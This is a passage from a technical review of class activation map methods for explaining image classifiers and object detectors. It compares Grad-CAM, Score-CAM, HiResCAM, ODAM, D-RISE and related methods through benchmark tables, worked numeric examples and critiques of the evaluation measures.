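| ResNet-18 | 42.90 | 17.85 | 12.81 | 69.98 | 74.24 | 77.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 32.99 | 12.82 | 8.61 | 75.27 | 75.86 | 78.14 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.38 | 11.38 | 7.20 | 76.40 | 76.34 | 78.55 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.06 | 11.12 | 7.20 | 76.09 | 73.16 | 75.38 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.12 | 9.74 | 5.37 | 77.62 | 74.61 | 75.60 |

The methods rank in the same order on all six networks by average drop, insertion and increase in confidence, with Score-CAM first and Grad-CAM last. On ADCC, which penalizes brightness, Score-CAM still leads on VGG-16 and the three ResNets, but Grad-CAM comes first on the two networks from the related ResNeXt family. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ score almost the same on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

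The large gap on VGG-16 may be due more to the set-up than to the methods. Grad-CAM's insertion score there was 19.56%, while Fake-CAM, which ranks pixels in a practically arbitrary order, scored 35.70%. Grad-CAM beat Fake-CAM on the other five networks.

Results for the same method on the same network also vary between studies. Grad-CAM's average drop on ImageNet with VGG-16 is 22.67% in Cai's study, 46.56% and 47.8% in the two original papers, and 66.42% in Poppi and colleagues' study. This range is wider than the gap between any two of the three methods in any of these studies.

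For ResNet-50, Poppi and colleagues report 12.82% for Grad-CAM++, close to Cai's 14.27%. Their Grad-CAM figures differ much more, at 32.99% and 13.84%, so Grad-CAM++ is far ahead in Poppi and colleagues' study and slightly behind in Cai's. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 30.36% for Grad-CAM, which is close to Poppi and colleagues' figure, but their 28.90% for Grad-CAM++ matches neither study. Differences between implementations of Grad-CAM may be one cause.

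Most 2026 comparisons of all three methods appear in papers that introduce a competitor. The researchers have an interest in how their own method scores, but not in how the older three rank. In *Fusion-CAM* (2026), Score-CAM had the lowest average drop of the three in five of six comparisons, and Grad-CAM had the lowest in the sixth (15.70%, against 16.80% for Score-CAM and 18.63% for Grad-CAM++). Score-CAM also beat Grad-CAM in all six on the difference between insertion and deletion.

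In the same results, Grad-CAM++'s rank depends heavily on the measure. It had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM in five of the six comparisons, but it raised the class probability less often in five of the six. A brighter map might produce this pattern by avoiding large drops but leaving in too much distracting background to raise the probability.

Results on localisation also vary. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compared maps from ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, on photographs of birds and pets. Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with outlines of the animals, ahead of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and the paper's own method. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) used brain scans and describes Grad-CAM++'s maps as more focused on tumours than those of Grad-CAM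 and Score-CAM.

An older medical study, *ACAT* (2023), ranks Score-CAM last. Its saliency maps scored 9.90%, while those from Grad-CAM++ (11.78%) and Grad-CAM (11.67%) scored practically the same as each other. Integrated gradients, which adds up pixel gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, scored 37.52%. The choice among the three CAM methods therefore affected the score much less than the choice between a CAM method and integrated gradients.

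### Testing the measures themselves

ADCC can also give a good score to a useless map. Domeniconi and colleagues made a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they found that it did about as well as real methods on both average drop and ADCC. With this map, the network still receives the whole photograph at half contrast. The map's complexity is about 0.5, and its coherency is 1 if the map is the same every time. If the average drop were 10%, the ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) ≈ 0.73, about the same as Grad-CAM++'s on ResNeXt-50.

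They then checked which measures agree with a known answer. Their artificial pictures show coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds that give no clue to the class, so a correct heatmap should highlight only the shape. They made maps with ten methods on four networks, compared each map with the shape, and calculated how well each measure's scores correlated with the match. They repeated this on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. Average drop had the lowest correlation with the known answer on both datasets.

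This is strong evidence against average drop, with two reservations. First, Domeniconi and colleagues took the CAM maps from the end of each network's shallowest stage, where maps are finer and noisier than at the usual layer. Second, their printed formula divides the lost probability by the masked image's probability instead of the full image's, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 would count as 100% instead of 50%. The formula may be a misprint, but if they calculated average drop this way, their measure differs from the one in the original papers.

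Domeniconi and colleagues' replacement, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but swaps average drop for ROAD (Remove and Debias). ROAD replaces pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings instead of black. It does this once starting from the most important pixel and once from the least important, and measures the difference in class probability. Changing the brightness of a map's pixels doesn't affect ROAD as long as their order stays the same. When the team raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which brightens its faint areas, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

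ARCC scores don't consistently favor Grad-CAM++ or Score-CAM. At the shallow layer on ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.22 and Score-CAM 0.24 on VGG-11, and both scored 0.37 on ResNet-18. Score-CAM led by 0.41 to 0.15 on Swin-Tiny, but Grad-CAM++ led by 0.47 to 0.34 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The test did not include plain Grad-CAM.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) object to insertion and deletion tests because the network may classify a blacked-out patch as another object. They instead change every pixel slightly to push the network towards a wrong answer, then undo the changes, starting with the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap. If the heatmap ranks the important pixels first, the network's confidence should recover quickly.

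In tests by Nieradzik and colleagues, SmoothGrad ranked first among 16 kinds of map, ahead of every CAM method, across 15 combinations of dataset and network. But they used pixel gradients to choose the changes to the image, and SmoothGrad is an average of pixel gradients. Their measure may therefore suit SmoothGrad for much the same reason that average drop suits Score-CAM. Their results did not change with a stronger attack, but that attack also uses gradients.

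Replacing black pixels with more natural ones may not produce stable rankings either. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings differed greatly between networks, datasets and test protocols, and that ROAD did no better than simple baselines on more varied networks and datasets. Rankings stayed consistent between checkpoints of a single training run.

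The older measures remain in use despite these criticisms. *DD-CAM* (2026) uses average drop, increase in confidence and ADCC to compare a new method with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), methods have similar scores on insertion and deletion but very different scores on average drop and increase in confidence. The paper reports an increase-in-confidence score of 12.75% for Score-CAM on ResNet-50, whereas Poppi and colleagues reported 46.00%.

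*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent benchmark that doesn't promote a new heatmap method. It tested 13 methods, not including Score-CAM, on eight networks, seven of them transformers or hybrids. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers, and Grad-CAM++ did especially badly on the plain vision transformer.

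Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the highest pointing-game scores on the convolutional network and most of the transformers when the target was a bounding box. When Nishankar and colleagues used exact object outlines instead, they found that most of this advantage came from boxes that were so easy to hit that scores were close to the maximum.

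## Do separate weights for each position give a truer and finer map?

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM compute their channel weights differently, but all three multiply each channel's feature map by a single number. Draelos and Carin point out that a positive weight preserves the map's pattern and a negative weight inverts it, but neither can rescale or reverse individual cells. If the later layers use a channel in one corner of the image but not in another, the channel still adds brightness in both.

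HiResCAM and LayerCAM avoid this by giving every cell of every channel its own weight.

### One weight for two dogs

Suppose the last grid has 2 × 2 cells and a single channel that responds to dogs, and one fully connected layer follows it. One dog is at top left and another at bottom right, and a furry cushion at bottom left weakly activates the same channel. The feature map and the layer's weights for "dog" are

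$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 4 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 4 × 0 = 2. The top-left dog adds 4 and the cushion subtracts 2. The bottom-right dog has no effect because the weight at its position is zero.

The derivative at each cell is that cell's weight in W. Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives, which gives a channel weight of (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25 and the map

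$$0.25\,A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two dogs are equally bright, even though removing the one at bottom right would not change the score. The cushion is half as bright, even though it lowered the score. Grad-CAM++ gives the channel a weight of 1/6 and Score-CAM a weight of 1, but rescaling removes the difference, so all three methods produce the same picture. In a network with many channels, the contributions in the bottom-right cell might cancel, but none of the methods ensures this.

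Multiplying A and W cell by cell gives a different result:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

These four numbers add up to the class score, and the ignored dog is dark.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, does this multiplication for every channel and adds up the results:

$$L_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Their proof that the map is faithful covers networks in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network, with a constant bias b, the class score and its derivatives are

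$$S^c=b+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}W^k_{ij}A^k_{ij},\qquad \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=W^k_{ij}$$

The value of the map in cell (i, j) is therefore $\sum_k W^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$, which is exactly what that cell contributed to the score. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where the coefficients in $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ describe the model in general, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain one prediction.

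HiResCAM also recovers the dog from an earlier example, which Grad-CAM erased because negative weights at 15 empty cells outweighed the positive weight at the dog's cell. HiResCAM multiplies each of those 15 weights by zero and gives the dog's cell its true contribution, 0.5 × 4 = 2.

In a GAP network, the derivative is the same in every cell of a channel, so HiResCAM gives the CAM map divided by Z, just as Grad-CAM does before its ReLU. For ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, HiResCAM therefore changes nothing at the last convolutional layer.

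The proof doesn't extend to VGG-16, which has more than one fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive applications, they recommend a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without GAP. HiResCAM can also fail when a score saturates. In the earlier network that caps its "dog" score at 1, both derivatives are zero when two dogs are present, so HiResCAM, like Grad-CAM, shows neither dog.

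### Tests on everyday photographs and chest scans

To compare the methods where they differ, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without GAP. They trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, and made maps for its 1,449 validation images.

They measured the distance between each map and the locations the network used. It was always 0 for HiResCAM, while Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's result isn't independent evidence, because the proof makes its map the standard of comparison. Grad-CAM's error varied between classes even within one network, from 0.63 for sofas to 2.57 for dogs in the ResNet.

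Grad-CAM's maps matched the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM's. With the best threshold for each method and class, the average overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap should never be used to test an explanation, but they accept it as a test of the network when the map is known to be faithful. They take HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that both networks used some background. That may be true, but a coarse map would overlap poorly with an outline even if the network had used only the object.

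They also showed online workers the two maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs, with five workers answering each question. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, and more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's map as the more focused in 53% of answers and HiResCAM's in 26%. Since HiResCAM's map was the accurate one, these preferences are a reason to discount human ratings as evidence of faithfulness, including those in the Grad-CAM++ paper.

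A misleading map matters more in medicine. In two chosen examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, suggesting that the network had used them to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested class activation maps on networks in which part of the image cannot affect the output. Any brightness a map shows in that part, which they call the dead zone, is an error.

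They began with a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a max pooling layer and one linear layer. Its filters and weights are random, except that every weight on the lower half of the grid is zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive in every cell whose patch of the image isn't black, even in the lower half. Brighter patches and more filters raise the guaranteed minimum.

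The final ReLU makes the expected value positive. With random weights, the sum in any cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. So the theorem shows that the dead zone isn't dark on average, although any one cell would be dark in about half of such networks. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained one.

They used a version of VGG-16 without its last max pooling layer, so its final grid has 14×14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they held every weight on the lower nine rows at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the class scores. The centres of the fifth row lie 72 pixels from the top of the image, and their receptive fields extend 98 pixels further down, to pixel row 170. The bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, are therefore a dead zone that cannot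 affect the scores.

The network still worked well, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the zeroed weights. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop was small because ImageNet's objects are mostly centred.

They then made two sets of 100 test images, with one image per animal class in each set. For the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For the second, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on another of the same kind, then cropped each picture so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone.

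Their measure takes the square root of the summed squares of the map's values, first in the dead zone and then over the whole map, and divides one by the other. A uniformly bright map would score √(54/224), or about 49%. The table gives the average for each method, as a percentage:

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
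| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

XGrad-CAM weights each derivative by the activation in its cell before averaging. Eigen-CAM uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of class, which explains why it did no better than a uniform map. The other methods' scores look more alarming than they are because taking the square root enlarges small shares. Grad-CAM's 22.7% corresponds to about 5% of the summed squares.

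Ablation-CAM's result shows most clearly that the error comes from giving each channel one weight for all positions. If a channel is active only in the dead zone, the lower nine rows, removing it does not change the class score, so its weight is zero. Any brightness there must therefore come from channels that are also active higher up. Two animals of the same class activate many of the same channels, and a single weight cannot brighten a channel on one animal and darken it on the other.

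HiResCAM avoids the error because the derivatives in the lower nine rows are all zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues left LayerCAM for future work, but its map would be dark in those rows for the same reason.

But HiResCAM's map can put evidence in the wrong place. After enlargement, it is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although the network can use everything above row 171. A dog lying between rows 89 and 170 could raise the score through the receptive fields of the fifth row of the last grid, and the map would show that evidence above the dog instead of on it. HiResCAM's weights and proof apply to that grid's cells, not to pixels.

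It isn't clear how large these errors are in ordinary networks. A standard VGG-16 has no zeroed rows and probably uses every position to some extent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer in their theorem by noting that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet applies global average pooling before that layer, so the layer can't have zero weights on only half the grid.

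### When highlighting both dogs is an error

In this experiment, a map that highlights both animals is wrong. A viewer who didn't know about the zeroed weights would think it had succeeded, because it covers every instance of the class. Grad-CAM++ put more brightness in the dead zone than Grad-CAM did, and a test that counted highlighted boxes would score it higher for this error.

Good coverage is therefore desirable only if the network used every instance. Hiding one dog and measuring the fall in the score doesn't establish whether the network used that dog, because the score may stay the same either if the network ignored it or if the other dog was enough by itself. Showing the network only that dog distinguishes these cases. In the network with the capped score, that dog alone still gives a score of 1. In the 2 × 2 example it gives 0, so a faithful map should leave it dark.

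### LayerCAM and the earlier layers

Despite its name, HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) has the same grid as Grad-CAM when both use the last convolutional layer. Separate weights improve resolution indirectly, by making the finer grids of earlier layers more useful.

A channel for stripes in an earlier layer might have the value 3 on both a cat and a deckchair. Suppose the later layers use the stripes on the cat, where the derivative is 0.4, but not those on the deckchair, where it is 0. If these were the only two cells, Grad-CAM would average the derivatives to 0.2 and give both objects 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With separate weights, the cat gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the deckchair gets 0.

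LayerCAM applies this idea with positive derivatives only:

$$L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

LayerCAM weights each position separately, makes maps this way at several depths of the network, and combines them. Unlike HiResCAM, it doesn't subtract evidence against the class, so it doesn't account for the whole score even in a network with one fully connected layer.

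In Cai and Abhayaratne's outline test on PASCAL VOC, with the best threshold for each method, LayerCAM's average overlap was 54.02%, compared with 44.83% for Grad-CAM and 43.61% for Grad-CAM++. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, LayerCAM's score was 26.59%, no better than CAM's 26.78% or Grad-CAM++'s 26.75%. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that only a few points in LayerCAM's combined map stay bright, so raising the threshold soon removes most of the object. Someone with annotated images can choose a threshold that keeps the advantage, but a person looking at a single heatmap may see scattered bright points.

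Eshghi and colleagues similarly warn that high-resolution methods as a group can amplify noise if they target the class only weakly.

### Refining fine maps with coarse ones

RefineCAM, from Domeniconi and colleagues, uses deep maps to suppress this noise. It makes a map at a shallow layer and at each of the chosen deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

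$$L^{\text{refined}}_{l}=\prod_{l'\ge l}L_{l'}$$

Multiplying the maps keeps a pixel bright only if it is bright at every depth, so the shallow layer supplies the outline and the deep layer determines which object stays bright. For example, if the shallow map gives 0.9 to the stripes on both a cat and a deckchair, and the deep map gives 0.8 to the cat and 0.05 to the deckchair, the products are 0.72 for the cat and 0.045 for the deckchair.

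RefineCAM works with any method that makes class activation maps. Domeniconi and colleagues tested five on 1,000 ImageNet images with their ARCC score, for which higher is better. Each entry shows the score of the shallow map before and after refinement:

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
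| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

The scores before refinement offer some support for separate weights. LayerCAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on all four networks and better than Score-CAM on three. But ShapleyCAM, which has one weight per channel, clearly beat LayerCAM on VGG-11.

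Refinement raised 13 of the 20 scores. It lowered all four for Guided Grad-CAM and four of the five on Swin-Tiny, the only transformer. Part of the gain may come from the measure, ARCC, because it penalises bright maps and multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to darken a map. Domeniconi and colleagues compared refined maps only with unrefined maps from the same shallow layer, so the table doesn't show whether refined maps improve on an ordinary map from the last layer.

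Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM can't restore a region that the original maps left out. It can also make a faint instance fainter, because it multiplies the maps together. If a small dog has 40% of the large dog's brightness in each of four maps, it has only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, in the product. A geometric mean, which takes the fourth root of the product, would keep it at 40%. Domeniconi and colleagues tested the geometric mean on 100 images, but plain multiplication had a higher ARCC for four of the five methods.

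### Region-CAM fills in similar areas

Cai and Abhayaratne's Region-CAM also draws on several layers, but it uses gradients and feature maps separately instead of multiplying them. At each cell it adds up the positive derivatives over all channels, then adds the maps from different depths. It groups the cells of a layer into ten clusters by the similarity of their channel values and replaces each cell's brightness with its cluster's average. It repeats this from deep layers to shallow ones, whose clusters follow object edges more closely.

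In the outline test, the summed gradients alone had an overlap of 54.09%, about the same as LayerCAM. Averaging them within clusters raised this to 60.12%, the score of the full Region-CAM method. Averaging helped more on VGG-16, where the gradients are noisier. In a test of bounding boxes on ImageNet, where the network also had to name the right class, the summed gradients succeeded on 43.1% of images and the averaged map on 51.7%. The comparison figures, taken from earlier work, are 43.6% for Grad-CAM and 47.2% for LayerCAM.

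Averaging fills in the parts of an object that the network hardly used. Cai and Abhayaratne want this because they use the maps to train other networks to outline objects. But when the map is meant to explain the network's output, averaging can bring back the error that separate weights removed. The clusters depend on what cells contain, not where they are, so two similar dogs may fall into the same cluster. In the 2 × 2 example, the derivative is 1 at the dog that counted and 0 at the one that didn't. If those two cells form a cluster, each gets 0.5, and the map highlights the ignored dog again.

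### Guided Grad-CAM and the randomisation tests

Guided Grad-CAM takes its detail from the pixel-level map of Guided Backpropagation, so it shows fine lines, such as the stripes on a cat, wherever the Grad-CAM map is bright.

There is good reason to doubt that these lines explain the prediction. Draelos and Carin cite randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in which Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced convincing pictures even when the network's trained weights had been replaced with random values or the network had been trained on random labels. Plain pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed the same tests. Draelos and Carin also cite work by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image because of how it handles ReLUs and max pooling. The sharp stripes may therefore come more from the photograph than from what the network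 learned about cats.

Domeniconi and colleagues still found unrefined Guided Grad-CAM to be among the best CAM methods on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. ARCC wouldn't detect this fault because it doesn't check whether a map depends on the network's training.

Multiplying gradients by activations may carry a similar risk in very early layers. HiResCAM applied to the pixels becomes Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel by its derivative and also failed the randomisation tests. Draelos and Carin attribute that failure to multiplying by the raw image, which HiResCAM avoids at deeper layers. But the first feature maps still resemble edge drawings of the photograph, so much of the sharpness in a detailed map made from them could come from the image.

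### Brain scans: is coarse resolution the cause?

A finer grid helps only if the coarse one was the problem. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that the coarse grid doesn't explain Grad-CAM's poor results on brain scans.

They used about 45,000 MRI scans from the UK Biobank, a large health database. For each of several brain structures, they trained a three-dimensional ResNet-50 to predict a measurement such as volume or thickness. These measurements normally vary with the rest of the brain, so they first subtracted the part predictable from other structures. To check that the remaining signal lay in the right place, they blanked out the structure in the scans and retrained the network. For the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the share of variation that the network could predict fell from 74% to 0%.

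A heatmap scored a hit if the correct structure was among the three regions it highlighted most. Siegel and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps at the end of each of ResNet's four groups of layers, of which the first has the finest grid. SmoothGrad served as a comparison. The hit rates were:

| Target | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (last) | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
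| Putamen, intensity | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

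Siegel and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM fails at every layer and that a finer grid doesn't help, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The third group did much better than the last on the hippocampus and somewhat better on the pallidum, but worse on four other targets. The last group also had a hit rate above 0.6 on four of the eight targets, so its failures were less uniform than they suggest.

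Moving to an earlier layer makes the grid finer, but it also makes the features simpler and Grad-CAM's single weight per channel less suitable, because the derivatives vary from cell to cell. Poor results at the earlier groups could come from any of these changes. At the last layer of a ResNet, averaging the gradient loses nothing, so it can't explain the failures there.

Grad-CAM's final ReLU may partly explain this. The networks predicted a quantity instead of a class, and an unusually small hippocampus should lower the prediction. If the software applied the usual ReLU, it would have removed that evidence from the map. Siegel and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may need to use the rest of the brain to predict the corrected measurement, in which case some brightness outside the target is legitimate.

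Their own explanation is that Grad-CAM suits natural images, where later layers assemble simple parts into objects. A brain lesion may be just a patch of unusually bright tissue, which the last layer might not represent in the same way. When they repeated the comparison on ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM matched the objects' outlines well and SmoothGrad did worse, the reverse of the result on brain scans. But they also attribute part of the problem to resolution, because the coarse grid of later layers may blur or lose small features. They included neither LayerCAM nor HiResCAM. Testing either one at the third group would help separate the effect of the grid from that of the single channel weight.

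## How can one instance be explained apart from the others?

Explaining one dog in a photograph separately from the others requires a model output specific to that dog. A classifier gives the whole photograph a single "dog" score. An object detector instead outputs a list of detections, each with four box coordinates and its own class scores, so two dogs normally produce two "dog" scores. Eshghi and colleagues therefore count a detector's box and class outputs among the possible targets of a class activation map.

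Even when people apply Grad-CAM to the score of a single detection, the map usually highlights every object of the class.

### Why Grad-CAM spreads over every dog

Suppose a detector's last grid is a single row of four cells, which hold a dog, a furry cushion, bare floor and a second dog. One channel responds to fur and has the values 4, 2, 0 and 4. The derivatives of the left dog's detection score with respect to these values are 0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0, so the right dog doesn't affect the score.

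Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 0.1 and multiplies the whole channel by that number. The map is 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.4, so both dogs are equally bright. As in the earlier 2×2 example, averaging has discarded the zero derivative that marked the right dog as irrelevant.

This does not affect a ResNet classifier at its last convolutional layer, but it does affect a detector built on the same ResNet. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, computes each detection's score from the features inside one region of the grid, so the score's derivatives outside that region are zero.

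*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in the object detector YOLOv3. Grad-CAM there amounts to displaying the single feature map that contains the chosen detection's score. That map also contains the scores of other detections, so similar objects all light up.

### Keeping the gradient's position

SSGrad-CAM, from 2022, keeps Grad-CAM's channel weight and adds a "space map" for each channel. Yamauchi, in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (2024), gives the formula, where Y is the class score of one detection:

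$$S^k_{ij}=\frac{\left|\partial Y/\partial A^k_{ij}\right|}{\max_{a,b}\left|\partial Y/\partial A^k_{ab}\right|},\qquad L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,S^k_{ij}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example, the space map is 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which turns the Grad-CAM map into 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. The right dog disappears, but the cushion remains at a quarter of the left dog's brightness. Although the cushion lowered the score, it still appears because the absolute value discards the sign of the derivative.

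Yamauchi's method, SSGrad-CAM++, replaces the averaged gradient with the weighted sum from Grad-CAM++. The formula for α is the same except that it adds up a feature map's values only inside the region that the detection's score depends on.

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, drop the channel weight altogether and multiply each cell by its own derivative:

$$L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)_{ij}A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

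Here Φ is a slight blur that smooths the derivatives of single cells, which tend to be noisy. Its width depends on the size of the detected object. Without the blur and the ReLU, the formula is the same as HiResCAM's. In the example, that formula gives 3.2, −0.8, 0 and 0, and the ReLU then leaves only the left dog. With the blur, some of the derivative could spread to a neighbouring cell, so two touching dogs might not separate so cleanly.

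Y can be any output with a derivative, so ODAM can also explain the position of one side of the box. The map for the class score tends to highlight the middle of an object, and the maps for the box coordinates highlight its extent. In one photograph, the detector misplaced the right side of a surfboard's box, and the map for that coordinate highlighted a person's leg.

### D-RISE: comparing detections under random masks

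D-RISE, from Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, needs no gradients or feature maps. It extends to detectors the random masking that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). A masked image has one "dog" score in a classifier but many detections in a detector, so D-RISE has to work out which of them corresponds to the original dog:

1. Fill a 16×16 grid with random ones and zeros, enlarge it, and crop it at a random offset to the size of the image. Make 5,000 such masks.
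2. Multiply the image by each mask and run the detector.
3. Compare every detection in the masked image with the target detection, and keep the highest similarity.
4. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its similarity.

The similarity is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$s=\text{box overlap}\times\text{class agreement}\times\text{objectness}$$

Box overlap is measured as in ImageNet's localisation test. Class agreement is the cosine similarity between the two boxes' class probabilities, and objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. D-RISE leaves out objectness for detectors that don't output it.

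Suppose a mask hides part of the left dog, and the detector still finds it with an overlap of 0.8, a class agreement of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9. The similarity is 0.68. The right dog may be fully visible, but its box doesn't overlap the target's, so its similarity is zero and it can't count as a detection of the left dog.

That stops working when the dogs overlap. If their boxes have an overlap of 0.5, the dog on the right can score 0.5 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48 even when the mask completely hides the dog on the left. Masks that show only the wrong dog then get considerable weight.

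With YOLOv3 on the COCO dataset of everyday scenes, the brightest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the detected object's box in 96.6% of cases, compared with 52.3% for Grad-CAM. D-RISE also did better on insertion (0.562 against 0.405) and deletion (0.044 against 0.076). It can also explain an object the detector missed, because the user can supply a box and a class as the target. For a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps.

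D-RISE is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, though one set of runs covers every detection in the image. Zhao and Chan report about 2 milliseconds per detection for ODAM.

*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a case in which a detector drew two boxes on an image with only one nodule. D-RISE produced a separate map for each box, while the other methods tested explained the correct and mistaken boxes together.

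### Do the maps pick out the right object?

Zhao and Chan measured how much of a map falls on objects other than the target. They calculated what share of the map's brightness within all the annotated boxes fell inside boxes other than the target's. They used FCOS, a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, on COCO and on CrowdHuman, whose photographs contain 22.6 people on average.

They also showed people 150 CrowdHuman maps per method and asked them to draw a box around the person the detector had found:

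| Method | Leak, COCO (lower is better) | Leak, CrowdHuman | Correct person chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 77.0% | 91.4% | 14.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 77.3% | 92.0% | 18.8% |
| D-RISE | 71.0% | 95.3% | 60.7% |
| ODAM | 34.8% | 56.9% | 94.0% |

The user study is the most direct evidence that explaining one detection can separate instances. Participants' answers could be marked right or wrong, unlike in studies where people choose the heatmap that looks better. Grad-CAM++ was hardly better than Grad-CAM at separating instances, as expected from its single weight per channel.

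ODAM's leak of 56.9% may be inflated because boxes in a crowd overlap, so a bright spot on the right person can also lie in someone else's box. When Zhao and Chan used exact outlines instead of boxes on COCO, the leak fell from 34.8% to 19.5%.

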